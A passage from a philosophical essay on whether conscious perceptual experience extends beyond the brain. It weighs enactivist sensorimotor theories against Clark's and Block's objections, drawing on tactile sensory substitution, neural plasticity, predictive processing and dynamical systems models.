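The change would have to be quick, because if her ability took days to fade without steering and days to return, her brain might simply be losing settings that it needs practice to maintain. The experimenter would also have to make sure she paid equal attention in both conditions. Even a clean result would not rule out the driving role, because her brain might register that the vibrations no longer changed with her movements.

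The existing evidence is thin but leans towards training. Bach-y-Rita's trained user recoiled when the camera zoomed in, though he had not caused the zoom. Hurley and Noë themselves wondered whether a magnetic pulse to the visual cortex of a blind Braille reader would still make her feel touch when she was not reading. Kupers and colleagues later found that such pulses alone made some trained blind participants feel touches on the tongue, which comes close to an answer.

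An enactivist might say that the woman doesn't need to be steering, as long as she *could* use her practical knowledge. Loughlin takes this weaker reading of sensorimotor theory from the philosopher Lawrence Shapiro and uses it to answer the objection that paralysed people can still see. But if this reading requires only that the woman used the loop in the past, it is compatible with Clark's view that her brain alone now produces her experience. The enactivist would then avoid the counterexamples by giving up the claim that distinguished enactivism from Clark's view.

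### When a brain area gets input from a new source

Hurley and Noë base their reply on neural plasticity, the brain's ability to change what its parts do. When an area of cortex starts to receive input from an unusual source, the person's experience sometimes comes to fit the new source. They call this cortical *deference*. In other cases, the area keeps its old role, and the person has the kind of experience it normally supports. They call this cortical *dominance*.

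Some amputees show dominance. The cortex that used to receive touch signals from the arm lies next to the area for the face, and after an amputation input from the face seems to spread into it. When their cheek is stroked, these patients feel a touch on both the cheek and the missing arm. Synaesthesia, in which one kind of stimulus regularly causes a second kind of experience, may be another example. Brain scans of people who see colours when they hear words have found activity in a visual area associated with colour. The colours seem to be perceptual, because in one test people who see digits in colour could immediately pick out a shape made of 5s among mirror-image 2s, which other people could not see.

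Braille readers who have been blind from birth or early childhood show deference. Reading by touch activates their visual cortex, and when researchers disrupted that area with magnetic pulses, the readers made mistakes and felt dots that were missing or out of place. The same pulses did not affect touch in sighted people. Researchers have also rerouted nerves from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the auditory cortex, which then developed a map of the retina. The ferrets had learned to respond differently to lights and sounds using the normal side of the brain. When only the rewired side could detect a light, they still responded to it as a light. Block suggested to Hurley and Noë that the rewiring might change what the cortex does without changing what the ferrets experience. This objection is hard to rule out for ferrets, but Hurley and Noë think the human reports rule it out for people.

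Hurley and Noë consider two simple explanations of the difference between deference and dominance. One is that deference occurs when the new input comes from another sense, and dominance when it comes from the same sense. Synaesthesia doesn't fit, because the input crosses from one sense to another and the old experience stays. The other explanation is that deference needs an early change, before the brain has settled. The evidence was mixed. One study found activity in the visual cortex during Braille reading both in four people blind from birth and in four who had lost their sight at an average age of about eight and a half. Another found none in people who had lost their sight at about fourteen or fifteen. Hurley and Noë add that even if age does matter, we would still need to know why.

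They propose that the new input has to become part of a pattern linking movement and sensation. Deference should occur when rerouting changes such a pattern systematically and the person can explore the result. If the person is passive, or the input has few links to movement and the other senses, the activity "dangles" and the area keeps its old role. They suggest that the input from the amputee's cheek dangles because the experimenter strokes it. They predict that the feeling in the phantom arm should give way if he strokes his own face while watching in a mirror.

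Many amputees presumably wash and shave in front of a mirror every day, so the prediction looks doubtful. It might still be right if this routine slowly changes the feeling, and Hurley and Noë mention evidence that touches felt in a phantom are unstable over time. They also admit they have no worked-out account of synaesthesia.

Even if the hypothesis is right, the need to explore the new pattern only explains how a brain area learns its new role. Clark's objection was about what happens once it has that role. The mirror box, invented by the neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran, is more relevant to that question. One of his patients had felt his phantom hand frozen in a painful position for ten years. Ramachandran asked him to try to move both hands while a mirror showed the intact hand in the place where he felt the phantom. He felt the phantom move, and the pain eased. Feedback from movement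 can evidently change an experience immediately, so a loop can do more than train the brain. But the hand he felt moving was missing, and the loop that produced the feeling ran through his intact hand and a mirror. The easiest explanation is that the loop drove activity in a brain that already had what it needed to produce the feeling.

Some people born without arms feel phantom arms. No sensorimotor loop ever ran through those limbs, which suggests that some bodily experience doesn't depend even on past training through the body part involved. Hurley and Noë attribute such cases to an innate body image that experience has never overwritten.

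### Goggles that swap left and right

The tactile device and reversing goggles change the relation between the world and the sense organs but leave the nerves as they were. Hurley and Noë extend the term "deference" to cover these cases. With left-right reversing goggles, an object on the left stimulates the part of the visual cortex that would normally respond to an object on the right. At first everything looks reversed, and the world seems to swing about when the wearer turns their head.

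In 1962 the psychologist James Taylor described how one wearer of reversing goggles adapted through intensive practice. After much cycling, buildings on the left looked as if they were on the left again, but the writing on their signs still looked reversed. The writing came to look normal only after he had practised reading. If we accept the report, the mixed stage is quite good evidence that training matters. The wearer saw the building and its sign at the same time through the same goggles, and the clearest difference between them was what he had practised. The case isn't decisive, because reading involves its own eye movements.

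Another psychologist, Charles Harris, denied that vision had changed. He thought the wearer's sense of where his limbs were had shifted to match the reversed view, and that the wearer had become so used to this view that it seemed normal. Hurley and Noë reply that on either account, some cortical activity comes to accompany a different experience. They prefer Taylor's account because Harris's requires the wearer to be wrong both about where his hand is and about how it looks and feels to him, with the two errors cancelling out in everything he does. They predict that if the wearer's practical know-how is exactly the same on both accounts, his experience is the same too. But this prediction comes from their theory, so it can't be independent evidence for it.

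### From what suffices to what explains

Hurley and Noë say that deference is compatible with the *neural supervenience* of experience, the view that two people can't differ in experience unless they also differ in some neural property. The same area of cortex can be active in different ways, so the different experiences of a Braille reader and a sighted person may go with different activity in the same area. Hurley and Noë therefore can't answer the training objection by saying that the experience differed while the brain activity was the same.

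Clark reports that Hurley, in a paper then awaiting publication, distinguished a "sufficiency question" from an explanatory one. The first is which system has to be active for someone to experience an object looming towards her. The second is why a particular neural state goes with looming. Hurley thought that the answer to the second has to mention the trained woman's body and the world, even if her neural activity is now enough for the experience.

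Hurley argued that ordinary vision and the tactile device give similar experiences because they share a pattern of interaction. They use different sense organs, and the device sends signals to areas of cortex that normally deal with touch. But many of the same contingencies hold for both. For example, things expand as the perceiver approaches them, and opaque objects hide whatever is behind them. Kiverstein and Farina call this the variable neural correlates argument, since the neural activity varies while the kind of experience stays the same, or the other way round. They also quote Hurley's 2010 chapter, in which she asks why only processes inside the skin should be able to explain the qualities of experience when the brain is constantly interacting with things outside it.

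Clark replies that people who think experience is in the head can give the same explanation. Many philosophers classify neural states by what they represent. On this view, activity in a sighted person's visual cortex and activity in the trained woman's touch areas belong together because both represent something coming closer. Others classify states by what they enable the person to do, such as ducking or reporting that a ball is approaching. Either way, a theorist can group the two states together, and even mention the history of interaction that gave them their content, while holding that the states are entirely neural.

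This reply succeeds, because what explains a thing's properties need not be part of the thing. A locksmith explaining a key's notches has to mention the lock it was cut to fit, but the lock is not part of the key. Hurley's 1998 subtraction test, which removes from the vehicle whatever explains only a capacity, supports Clark. Why a *type* of neural state goes with a *type* of experience seems to be a question about the capacity, so her test would seem to remove most of the answer from the vehicle. She could still insist that a loop running now also explains the particular experience, but the case of the trained woman doesn't show this.

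Kiverstein and Farina concede Clark's criticisms and think that the argument from variable correlates can at best end in a stalemate. They then give another argument that the woman's conscious mind extends into her device, based on Clark's own distinction between merely using a tool and incorporating it. In macaques that had learned to reach for food with a rake, certain neurons that respond to both sight and touch began to respond to things near the rake's tip, as if the rake were part of the arm. Kiverstein and Farina argue that the woman's brain incorporates the camera and vibrators in the same way. They think that she and the device therefore form one system, and that Clark, who accepts extended minds in other cases, should accept that her experiences have a partly technological vehicle.

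But the change in the macaques' neurons is a lasting effect of practice on the brain, which is what Clark's objection describes. The philosopher David Chalmers raised another difficulty with Kiverstein and Farina. The device does the job of an eye, and nobody counts the eyes among the neural correlates of consciousness, so it may extend perception without extending conscious experience. They answer that eyes may contribute more to experience than Chalmers assumes, because a device's limits affect what its users experience. The tactile device, for example, gives them no colour. This is true, but a cause of an experience can also limit what the experience is like, so their reply doesn't answer Block's objection.

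### Do sensorimotor patterns make experience intelligible?

Hurley and Noë have one more reason for looking beyond the brain. Philosophers use the term *explanatory gap* for the difficulty of explaining why physical processes go with the experiences they do. Hurley and Noë concentrate on two *comparative* gaps, why certain neural activity goes with seeing rather than hearing, and why it goes with seeing red rather than green. They set aside the *absolute* gap, why there is any experience at all. They argue that someone small enough to wander through the visual system couldn't tell from the firing of its neurons whether any experience was going on, let alone a visual one. But they think that when we learn that seeing involves one pattern of movement and sensation and hearing another, we have an "aha" reaction and no longer need to ask why the first pattern goes with seeing.

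Dung, in *Against the explanatory argument for enactivism* (2022), reconstructs the argument as follows. We should prefer theories on which the *material realiser* of an experience, the physical property in virtue of which someone has it, makes the experience intelligible. Sensorimotor patterns make experiences intelligible in a way that purely neural realisers don't, so we should prefer enactivism. Noë holds that we could never be justified in believing that something realises an experience if it didn't explain the experience at all. Dung suggests that a correlation without exceptions, together with experiments that change the experience by changing the realiser, might be enough to justify that belief. But he agrees that explanatory power counts as evidence.

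His objection is that "material realiser" can mean two things. On a *narrow* reading, it refers to low-level physical detail with no theory attached. A list of firing neurons then explains nothing about experience, and neither does a longer list that adds contracting muscles and light bouncing off a chair. Enactivists explain experience by describing these processes more abstractly, as the exercise of practical knowledge. On a *wide* reading, the term covers the realiser together with a theory of what it does. Enactivism can then explain something, but so can theories that keep the realiser inside the brain.

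Dung's example is *global workspace theory*, which holds that a mental representation is conscious when many cognitive processes can use it. Neurons with long fibres are supposed to broadcast information across the cortex. Neurons in the sensory areas respond to particular features of the world, and a feature becomes part of experience when the activity representing it is strong enough to enter the workspace. The theory therefore offers some explanation of why certain activity is conscious and why it presents one thing rather than another. This goes further than Clark's reply to the same argument, which was that a neural account could in principle explain why people say and do what they do when they see. Dung rightly adds that an enactivist who has an actual explanation is ahead of someone who only promises one.

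The dilemma is a convincing reply to the general claim that only enactivism can make experience intelligible. Dung is less convincing on what distinguishes the senses. He suggests that neurons may count as visual because they are embedded in the visual cortex, but in a Braille reader neurons there support feelings of touch. He sets plasticity aside as a separate argument, yet it bears directly on this suggestion. Someone who holds that experience takes place in the brain does better to follow Clark and classify neural activity by what it represents or enables the person to do. To explain why the activity represents a raised dot or an approaching ball, she may well have to describe how the person has explored such things. Hurley and Noë could then be right about why the activity goes with a certain experience, and Clark could still be right that the experience takes place in the brain.

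The "aha" reaction also may not explain much. The rules of occlusion and approach help explain why using the tactile device resembles seeing in its spatial layout, but they don't explain why seeing feels the way it does, and Clark says Hurley and Noë admit this. Dell'Anna and Paternoster add that moving part of the vehicle outside the head would not close this explanatory gap, because the brain would still be part of the vehicle and we would still have to explain how the whole process produces experience.

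The patterns are also mostly about what *would* happen. When the trained woman holds the camera still and perceives a chair, part of the explanation of her experience is the vibrations she would feel if she turned the camera. A movement she isn't making can't be part of a process happening now, so if these possibilities affect her present experience, something about her present state must make her ready for them.

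## What a perceiver keeps after training

O'Regan and Noë hold that people see by using their mastery of sensorimotor contingencies. Mastery is a kind of practical knowledge, which people keep even when they are not using it. A swimmer still knows how to swim when she is asleep. If mastery in seeing is like this, training leaves a person with a lasting state, and her brain's parameters are the obvious place to look for it. But if mastery exists only while someone is using it, it may also require moving eyes and a scene that looks different as they move.

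### Two readings of "mastery"

On the *weak reading* of sensorimotor theory, which Loughlin takes from Shapiro, a person needs only to have acted in the past in ways that gave her the relevant knowledge. The *strong reading* requires her to be making the relevant movements now.

O'Regan and Noë's words support both readings. They write that the feeling of seeing a stationary object consists in knowing that the object would shift one way on the retina if the eye moved left, and the other way if it moved right. Someone staring at a doorknob can know this without moving her eyes, which fits the weak reading. But O'Regan and Noë also describe seeing as a way of exploring the world. Exploring is something a person does at a particular time, which fits the other reading.

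Mastery could mean something that these two readings don't cover. Loughlin restates the weak one as a requirement that the person has the *potential* to exercise her knowledge, but a pianist with two broken wrists has learned to play and can't play today. People can also use knowledge without moving, as a chess player does when she thinks through an exchange of pieces. This suggests a third reading, on which mastery is at work in the person's present neural activity whether or not she moves. In the notation for the walk round a tomato, the weak reading concerns the parameters *θ*, the third concerns the neural activity *X*, and the strong reading concerns the whole loop, including the movements *M*, so only the strong reading requires anything outside the nervous system.

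### Loughlin's dilemma

Loughlin argues that neither of Shapiro's readings gives sensorimotor theory what it needs. His argument has six steps:

1. According to the theory, practical knowledge of sensorimotor contingencies is part of what visual experience consists in.
2. On the strong reading, someone who can't move can't have the experience.
3. Paralysed people still have experiences, so the strong reading is false.
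4. On the weak reading, paralysed people keep their experiences because they keep the knowledge.
5. But on the weak reading, all the movements that gave them the knowledge may lie in the past. Clark can accept this and add that the movements set parameters in the brain, which is now enough for the experience.
6. Block can then say that moving helped to cause the experience and is not part of it.

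The theory therefore either conflicts with the evidence or no longer differs from its critics' view. Loughlin mentions that sensorimotor theorists could accept this by dropping the claim about what constitutes experience and keeping a claim about how to investigate it. The work on compasses, belts and colour would still be nearly as interesting, but he would rather defend the original claim.

The dilemma is a good one, but Loughlin overstates what follows from the weak reading. He says that once someone has acquired the experience of seeing a stationary object, she no longer needs the know-how. But the weak reading puts only the *acquiring* of the knowledge in the past. She still has it, and it may be what distinguishes perceiving a chair from feeling a buzz on the back. An enactivist can therefore still say that sensorimotor knowledge is part of what makes the experience what it is. This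 is a substantial thesis, since many theorists have thought that seeing depends on building a detailed inner picture. However, it doesn't place the vehicle of experience outside the head, so Clark has no need to reject it.

The chess player's reading doesn't avoid the problem either. It correctly allows that paralysed people can see, because they can use their knowledge without moving. But using the knowledge would then consist of neural activity, and a brain with the same parameters and the same activity would use it in the same way. The enactivist needs a reason to think that someone who holds still and looks at a scene is also using something in the scene.

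### Detail that is there when she looks

Noë's attempt to supply this reason starts from how little the eye takes in at once. Clark explains that almost all the retina's colour-sensitive cells are in its centre, and that only the centre is highly sensitive to fine detail. Yet people don't experience the world as a small, sharp, coloured patch surrounded by a grey blur.

Clark describes two explanations. One, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett and others have defended, is that the richness is an illusion. A person can get colour and detail from any part of the scene by flicking her eyes towards it, and she mistakes this easy access for detail she already has. The other explanation, Noë's, is that the richness is real. On his account, the detail is *virtually present*, in the way that files on a remote server are present on a desktop. The user has no copies of the files but can open any of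 them at will. The perceiver's experience depends on what her brain currently registers, on her ability to move her eyes, and on the actual detail in the scene. If this is right, the scene contributes to her experience even where she isn't looking.

Lee and Millar (2025), in *Mechanisms of skilful interaction*, mention a finding consistent with both explanations. When blotches like mud splashes appear on a picture just as part of it changes, viewers often miss even large changes. This suggests that they weren't holding a detailed copy of the picture to compare it with. The finding doesn't show whether the richness they seemed to experience was an illusion.

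Noë himself saw a weakness in the server comparison. A file that someone could open is only potentially on her screen, while the dispute is about actual experience. He answered that experience can't be divided into an actual part and a merely potential part. Even someone who looks straight at one patch of a colourful shirt can't attend to all of the patch's parts and structure at once, so they too are present only as things she could attend to. The same is true of any smaller patch she picks. Noë concludes that experience is "virtual all the way in".

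Clark says he isn't sure what this argument is supposed to show, and he considers two interpretations. If Noë means that people can always attend to more detail, this is true but has no bearing on where the vehicle of experience is. If he means that no experience consists in a single momentary state of the brain, Clark is willing to agree. But then the experience might consist in neural activity that unfolds over time in a certain way, which could all happen in the head.

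Clark's criticism seems right, and the distinction between vehicle and content helps explain why Noë's argument is tempting. Whatever a person attends to seems to have more to it than she has taken in, but this is a fact about what her experience presents to her. It doesn't follow that the physical process by which she has the experience is also incomplete, with its remaining parts in the shirt.

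Some virtual reality headsets can be used to test the scene's role in experience. They track the wearer's eyes and draw full detail only where she is looking. When this works well, the whole scene looks detailed to her, although at any moment most of the detail doesn't exist anywhere. Noë could reply that the detail is still accessible, because the headset supplies it whenever she moves her eyes. But he would then have to give up the idea that the unseen detail itself contributes to her present experience. He could appeal only to her readiness to find detail and the fact that the headset would supply it. The readiness is in her, and the critic will ask what the headset's ability to supply more detail adds to her experience before she moves her eyes.

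### Seeing without know-how

Hutto (2005), in *Knowing what?*, agrees with sensorimotor theorists that the character of an experience depends on sensorimotor contingencies. But he thinks they are wrong to claim that perceivers must also have knowledge of those contingencies, even if that knowledge is only practical.

Part of Hutto's complaint is about wording. O'Regan and Noë say the knowledge is practical, and O'Regan, in a later paper with Erik Myin, compares it to the skill of tying one's shoelaces. But O'Regan and Noë also write about the brain "judging" that an object is stationary or "concluding" that it is hallucinating, which are things one does with facts, not skills. If we take these words literally, the brain consults stored rules, which is the view enactivists set out to replace. Hutto compares this to supposing that a falling rock has mastered the law of gravity. The law describes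 how rocks fall, and the rock doesn't have to consult it. He thinks that the laws of sensorimotor contingency similarly describe what happens when eyes move, and that eyes and brains don't need to master them.

Hutto rewrites the sentence about the stationary object to treat the knowledge as practical, so that seeing the object requires the person to know how to move her eyes to make its image shift on her retina. This is clearly wrong, since most people have never thought about their retinas and couldn't show anyone how to produce such a shift, whereas someone who can tie her laces can teach a child to do it. Hutto thinks seeing is more like breathing, which people simply do. He also considers someone whose mastery is slightly faulty. If she would still see, only differently, then seeing as such doesn't seem to depend on the mastery.

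He therefore removes the word "knowledge" and keeps the rest. In his version, seeing a stationary object consists in the *fact* that its image would shift one way if the eye moved left and the other way if it moved right. The perceiver doesn't have to know this.

Loughlin believes this gives the theory a way out of his dilemma. If no knowledge is involved, we don't have to choose between having it and exercising it. And if facts about how a body engages with things explain both how an experience comes about and what it is, then Block can't separate the two questions. Loughlin says that paralysed people still have bodies, and that their experience will differ from other people's only to the extent that their embodiment does.

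This doesn't answer Block, because something can explain both how a thing comes about and what it is like without being part of it. The shape of a trumpet explains how a player produces a note and why the note sounds brassy, but the trumpet isn't part of the sound. Loughlin also doesn't specify which differences in embodiment matter or how much, so the treatment of paralysis is too vague to test.

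The facts that Hutto appeals to also hold when nobody is seeing anything. If a surgeon props open the eye of a deeply anaesthetised patient, it is still true that the image of the operating lamp would shift across the retina if the eye moved left, just as it would in someone awake. Yet the patient presumably sees nothing. Hutto could reasonably add that the person has to be actively engaging with the lamp, but then the problem of people who can't move comes back.

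The trained user of Bach-y-Rita's tactile device is the hardest case for the radical view. Her body, the camera, the room and the laws by which turning the camera changes the vibrations are the same before and after practice. Yet at first she feels a buzz, and later she perceives a chair. Facts about contingencies can't explain this difference, because they haven't changed. Facts about her embodiment can explain it if they include the changes that practice made in her nervous system, but then the explanation relies on stored parameters after all. If Hutto replied that she also steers more skilfully now, her changed parameters would explain that too. His comparison with breathing doesn't fit someone who had to train to perceive this way, though it may fit ordinary seeing.

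Loughlin takes another argument from *Radicalizing Enactivism*, a 2013 book by Hutto and Myin. Many people who think that experience is in the head say that the brain has a special role because it processes information about the world. Hutto and Myin think the brain has this information only in the sense that its states are correlated with the world, as the number of rings in a tree is correlated with the tree's age. Someone can use the rings to work out how old the tree is, but the rings have no content that could be true or false. If Hutto and Myin are right, states with content don't occur in basic perception, so they can't give the brain a special role.

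If Hutto and Myin are right, theorists who explain experience by content have a serious problem. But someone can believe that the brain is enough for experience without believing that it contains anything with content. She could identify the relevant neural activity by what causes it and what it makes the person do, an option Clark mentions. Loughlin also admits that he sets aside the possibility that the brain has some special mechanism for producing experience. Many of Block's allies expect neuroscientists to find such a mechanism, so the argument doesn't address their main reason for favouring the brain.

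### A model that predicts the senses

The most detailed proposal about what training might leave behind in the brain comes from *predictive processing*, a family of theories on which the brain continually predicts its own sensory input. The predictions come from a *generative model*, a set of connections shaped by earlier experience. The model can produce the signals one would expect from a given object or scene.

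Suppose that *v* is the brain's current estimate of what is in front of the person, for example a tomato half a metre away. The model takes this estimate and a movement *m*, and produces a prediction of the next sensory input:

ŝ(m) = G(v, m, θ).

The *prediction error* is the difference between the actual input and the prediction:

e = s − ŝ(m).

If the error is small, the estimate stands. *Sensorimotor predictions shape reported conscious visual experience* describes two ways to reduce a large error. The brain can revise the estimate, perhaps to a photograph of a tomato, or the person can act so that the input comes to match the prediction, which researchers call *active inference*. On these theories, the brain gives less weight to unreliable errors, such as visual errors in fog. This weight is called the *precision* of the signal.

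"Prediction" here refers to signals that tend to cancel the ones arriving from the senses, and it doesn't have to be conscious. The mismatch neurons that Attinger and colleagues found in mice are a simple example, since signals from running and visual flow roughly cancel in them until the walls stop moving.

*Distinguishing volumetric content from perceptual presence within a predictive processing framework* emphasises that a single view is usually compatible with many estimates. Background knowledge and movement both help to decide between them. Suppose a real tomato and a photograph of one would look exactly the same from where a person is standing, and what she knows about kitchens makes a real tomato 19 times as likely as a photograph. She takes a step to the left. If the tomato is real, there is a 90 per cent chance that she will notice a new strip of skin, and if it is a photograph,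 there is a 10 per cent chance that she will think she does. She notices nothing new, so the odds in favour of a real tomato fall from 19:1 to about 2:1 (19 × 0.1/0.9). If she takes another step with the same result, a photograph becomes about four times as likely as a real tomato. The figures are invented, but predictive processing theorists believe the brain carries out this calculation in some approximate form.

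The example also shows what mastery of a sensorimotor contingency could be. The model *G*, with parameters *θ*, approximates how the input changes with movement. Training improves this approximation, and the person keeps it afterwards, even when she is standing still.

Clark argued in 2012, in reply to criticism from the enactivist philosopher Dave Ward, that a generative model could explain the features of experience that Ward thought only an enactivist could explain. One of Noë's examples is a cat behind a picket fence, which looks like a whole cat although the slats hide much of it. An enactivist says that the hidden parts seem present because the perceiver knows how to bring them into view. Clark can say that her brain's best estimate is a whole cat, and that this estimate, with the predictions it supports, gives her the experience. The model can also produce activity when there is no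 cat, which helps to explain imagery and dreams. This account improves considerably on the earlier suggestion that movement sets some unspecified parameters, because it specifies what the parameters are for.

### Predictions about movements that nobody makes

The neuroscientist Anil Seth combined the two approaches. In *A predictive processing theory of sensorimotor contingencies* (2014), he complains that sensorimotor theorists never made clear what mechanism underlies mastery. He proposes that it is a generative model that, as Lee and Millar describe it, encodes the likely causes of both the current input and the input that would follow from actions the person could take but may not. Seth calls such a model *counterfactually rich* if it contains many predictions about these possible actions.

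Seth uses this idea to explain *perceptual presence*, the way in which perceived objects seem real and part of the world. A person's model for a tomato contains many predictions about what she would see if she leaned left, picked the tomato up or turned it over. The coloured patch that people see after a camera flash is different. It goes wherever the eye goes, no movement reveals another side of it, and nobody reaches out to touch it. On Seth's account, the tomato seems to be there in the kitchen, unlike the patch, because its model is much richer in such predictions.

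Lee and Millar quote Seth's view that the physical vehicles of perceptual experience "remain fully intracranial" (inside the skull). His proposal is therefore an unusual sensorimotor theory, in which experience requires knowledge of the loop but does not include the loop itself.

His test case is synaesthesia. According to *Exploring the link between synesthesia and lucid dreaming through perceptual presence*, about 1 per cent of people experience colours (the *concurrents*) when they see letters or digits (the *inducers*). The pairings are automatic, differ from person to person and remain stable over long periods. *A predictive processing theory of sensorimotor contingencies* explains why synaesthesia is awkward for sensorimotor theory. If experience is the exercise of sensorimotor mastery, it isn't clear why synaesthetes experience the colour at all, because it is hard to find any sensorimotor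 contingencies that it obeys. The colour also appears to lack presence. Someone who experiences red when she reads a black *A* doesn't usually think that the ink is red.

Seth argues that the synaesthete's red lacks presence because her brain's model can produce the colour but makes few predictions about how it would change. Real red ink looks different when someone tilts the page, moves it into the shade or covers it with a finger. Her red doesn't come from a surface that reflects light, so her brain has never had such changes to learn from. If this is correct, sensorimotor knowledge accounts for whether the red seems real to her, and something else accounts for the colour.

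Di Paolo (2014), in *The worldly constituents of perceptual presence*, doubts that counterfactual richness can fully explain perceptual presence, as Seth proposes. One objection uses an example of Seth's own. An ellipse alone on a page looks like an ellipse, but as the top of a drawn cylinder it looks like a circle seen at an angle. On Seth's account, the cylinder brings richer predictions. The added richness changes the figure's apparent shape, but both drawings seem equally real as marks on paper.

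The example suggests that "presence" covers two things: how the hidden back of a tomato can be part of what someone experiences, which was Noë's main interest, and why the tomato seems real, which is Seth's. A skilful painting may give a strong impression of a solid tomato with a back, although nobody takes the tomato to be real. Predictions about what we would see if we moved seem well suited to explaining the impression of a solid shape. To explain the sense of reality, Seth may need to add that these predictions come true when the person moves. They fail for the cylinder drawing, because the reader sees no more of the cylinder when she tilts her head.

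Di Paolo also questions Seth's treatment of synaesthesia. In predictive models, the levels nearest the senses deal with simple features such as edges, and higher levels deal with objects. Seth suggests that the synaesthete's link between letter and colour is at an intermediate level and has unusually high precision, which protects it from correction when the letter turns out to be black. Di Paolo replies that accurate "what if I moved" predictions need regular correction from the senses. If errors can reach the intermediate levels in ordinary perception, Seth has to explain why they leave the synaesthete with a colour that doesn't seem real instead of removing it. Seth could say that the high precision blocks these particular errors, but he would need independent evidence of that.

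Di Paolo then argues that sensory input carries only what actually happens, while the relation between a person and her surroundings also determines what *would* happen. Someone walking up a slope has a tendency to roll or slide down at every step, even though she is moving up, and this tendency is real whether or not she notices it. Di Paolo suggests defining presence as sensitivity to this structure of possibilities. Since the slope helps determine the possibilities, he concludes that presence has constituents in the world.

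The premise about the slope is true and important, but it doesn't support so strong a conclusion. If the tendency is there whether or not the walker notices it, it affects her experience only through her sensitivity to it, which depends on the strain in her calves, the signals from her inner ears and whatever she has learned about hills. The slope causes some of these and trained others in the past. Di Paolo says that his conclusion depends on refusing to treat presence as merely in the head. Seth accepts that it is in the head, so he can agree about the slope and keep his theory.

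Seth's proposal also needs to be clearer about when the brain makes its many predictions. The model might compute them now, while the person stands still, in which case they are part of her present neural activity. Or it might compute each one only when she is about to make the corresponding movement, in which case the predictions exist until then only as settings in *θ*. The second option requires less computation, since there are endless movements she could make. But then Seth needs to explain how predictions her brain isn't making contribute to what she experiences now. Noë had the same problem explaining how detail that nobody is looking at contributes to experience.

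### Does the model represent anything?

Enactivists most often reply to Seth that the brain can do all this without representing the world. Myin, Zahidi and Degenaar, in *Perceptual presence enacted*, argue that we don't have to accept representations to explain presence and synaesthesia, because non-representational sensorimotor accounts of both are possible. Downey goes further and tries to claim predictive processing itself for enactivism.

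In *Radical Sensorimotor Enactivism & Predictive Processing*, Downey describes sensorimotor knowledge at two levels. At the level of the person, it is a set of dispositions to behave in certain ways, such as stepping round a branch or turning towards a voice. At the level of the brain, it is a set of causal links between sensory inputs and motor outputs. On this account, a person becomes conscious of what she perceives when she attends to it. Downey imagines two people walking the same way through a park, one attending to the roses and the breeze and the other worrying about money. Both see well enough to avoid tripping, but only the first is conscious of her surroundings.

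Downey uses an argument by the philosopher Nico Orlandi to argue that the predictive brain has no representations. Orlandi starts from William Ramsey's test, which counts something in the brain as a representation only if it does a job like that of a familiar representation, such as a map. Orlandi says that prediction and error signals merely vary with the signals next to them, and that background expectations merely make some patterns of activity more likely than others. Downey compares this to the pump in a fountain, which keeps most of the water in the bottom bowl and sends a little back to the top. The pump affects how the water flows, but it doesn't represent the water.

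The comparison works better for some parts of the theory than for others. Lee and Millar describe a stricter account of representation, on which a mechanism represents something if its structure matches the thing's, the match helps explain why the animal succeeds, and the animal can correct the mechanism when it fails. Their standard example is the brain's maps of an animal's surroundings. A generative model seems to fit this description, whereas a pump doesn't adjust itself to match anything. Predictions about movements the person never makes are particularly hard to describe as mere variation with neighbouring signals, because the predicted input never arrives. Downey could treat them as the brain's dispositions to respond in a certain way if the person moves. Some enactivists would reject the stricter account anyway. They agree that a structure can match something in the world and guide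 behaviour, but deny that this gives it content that could be true or false.

Whether training leaves behind a model of the world or a set of biases and causal links is a separate question from where experience takes place. Downey argues for biases and causal links, but he still says that organisms can perceive only if they have sensorimotor knowledge based in the brain. Clark could accept what Downey says about pumps and still hold that the biased brain is enough. Downey involves the rest of the organism because he explains conscious perception as a kind of attentive behaviour. If he means actual behaviour, his theory has the same difficulty with paralysis as the strong reading of mastery. If he means dispositions to behave, their basis is in the brain, as he says himself.

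The separation also helps the enactivist. Lee and Millar argue that representations in the brain don't rule out an enactive account of experience. A map-like mechanism could help someone interact skilfully with a tomato, while the experience consisted in the interaction. They prefer this to Seth's choice, which they think gives up one of the main attractions of sensorimotor theory, the idea that a sponge's softness is just the way it gives when someone presses it. Finding a generative model in the brain therefore wouldn't refute enactivism, because it would provide a candidate for the part played by *θ* and *X* but leave open whether anything else is part of the experience.

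### Does the model extend beyond the brain?

Michael Kirchhoff and Julian Kiverstein accept the predictive account, but they propose that the generative model is "realised not only in the brain but also in an extended dynamic singularity" (in a passage from their 2019 book that Lee and Millar quote). By this they mean a network of continuous feedback loops, some inside the body and others passing through the world.

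Active inference makes this idea more plausible than it may sound. A person can reduce prediction error by moving, and often does. When she isn't sure whether the tomato is real, she leans to one side and finds out from the light that then reaches her eyes. The process of reducing the error therefore passes through her neck muscles, the tomato and her eyes. If having the experience consists in that process, part of its vehicle is outside her nervous system.

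But the model, *θ*, can be entirely in the brain even if the process of reducing prediction error is not. Someone correcting a street map walks round the town, compares the streets with the lines and redraws them. She holds the map in her hand even though correcting it involves the whole town. Kirchhoff and Kiverstein may reply that this comparison treats the model as a finished object, when it exists only in the continuing exchange between brain and world. They have a theory of how a process can be constituted over time to support this reply. Without such a theory, Clark can describe the world as having the driving role in every turn of the loop, where it supplies new input and the brain revises its estimate.

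Predictive processing challenges the assumption, shared by Clark's objection and most of the experiments on training, that parameters can be set first and used afterwards. In a predictive brain, the same error that changes the estimate within a fraction of a second can also alter the model slightly, which improves the next prediction. A person who finds a photograph where she expected a tomato corrects what she sees and also becomes slightly less likely to expect a real tomato on that counter. Her training therefore continues as she perceives, and how much this matters depends on how quickly the parameters change compared with the experience.

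## Loops in which learning and acting are one process

Clark's objection relies on the idea that parameters are set first and used afterwards. A group of enactivists who build mathematical models, several of them at the University of the Basque Country, challenges this idea more sharply. They describe perceptual skills as never finished, and in one of their models a skill gradually decays unless the agent keeps performing it.

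### Four meanings of "sensorimotor contingency"

In most of their examples of sensorimotor contingencies, O'Regan and Noë take the movement as given and consider only its effect on sensory input. Buhrmann, Di Paolo and Barandiaran (2013), in *A Dynamical Systems Account of Sensorimotor Contingencies*, object that this leaves out why the perceiver makes the movement. People squeeze sponges and stroke table tops, seldom the reverse, so what they perceive must also guide how they move.

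Their equations treat an agent and its surroundings as one system that changes continuously. In the letters used for the walk round the tomato, with the world *w* split into the environment *e* and the position and posture of the body *b*, the equations are in outline:

- de/dt = H(e, b): the environment changes by itself and in response to the body.
- ds/dt = R(e, x): the environment, together with the agent's neural state, determines how the sensory input changes.
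- dx/dt = F(x, s, θ): the neural state changes depending on itself, the input and the parameters.
- dm/dt = G(x, θ): the neural state changes the motor commands.
- db/dt = B(m): the motor commands move the body.

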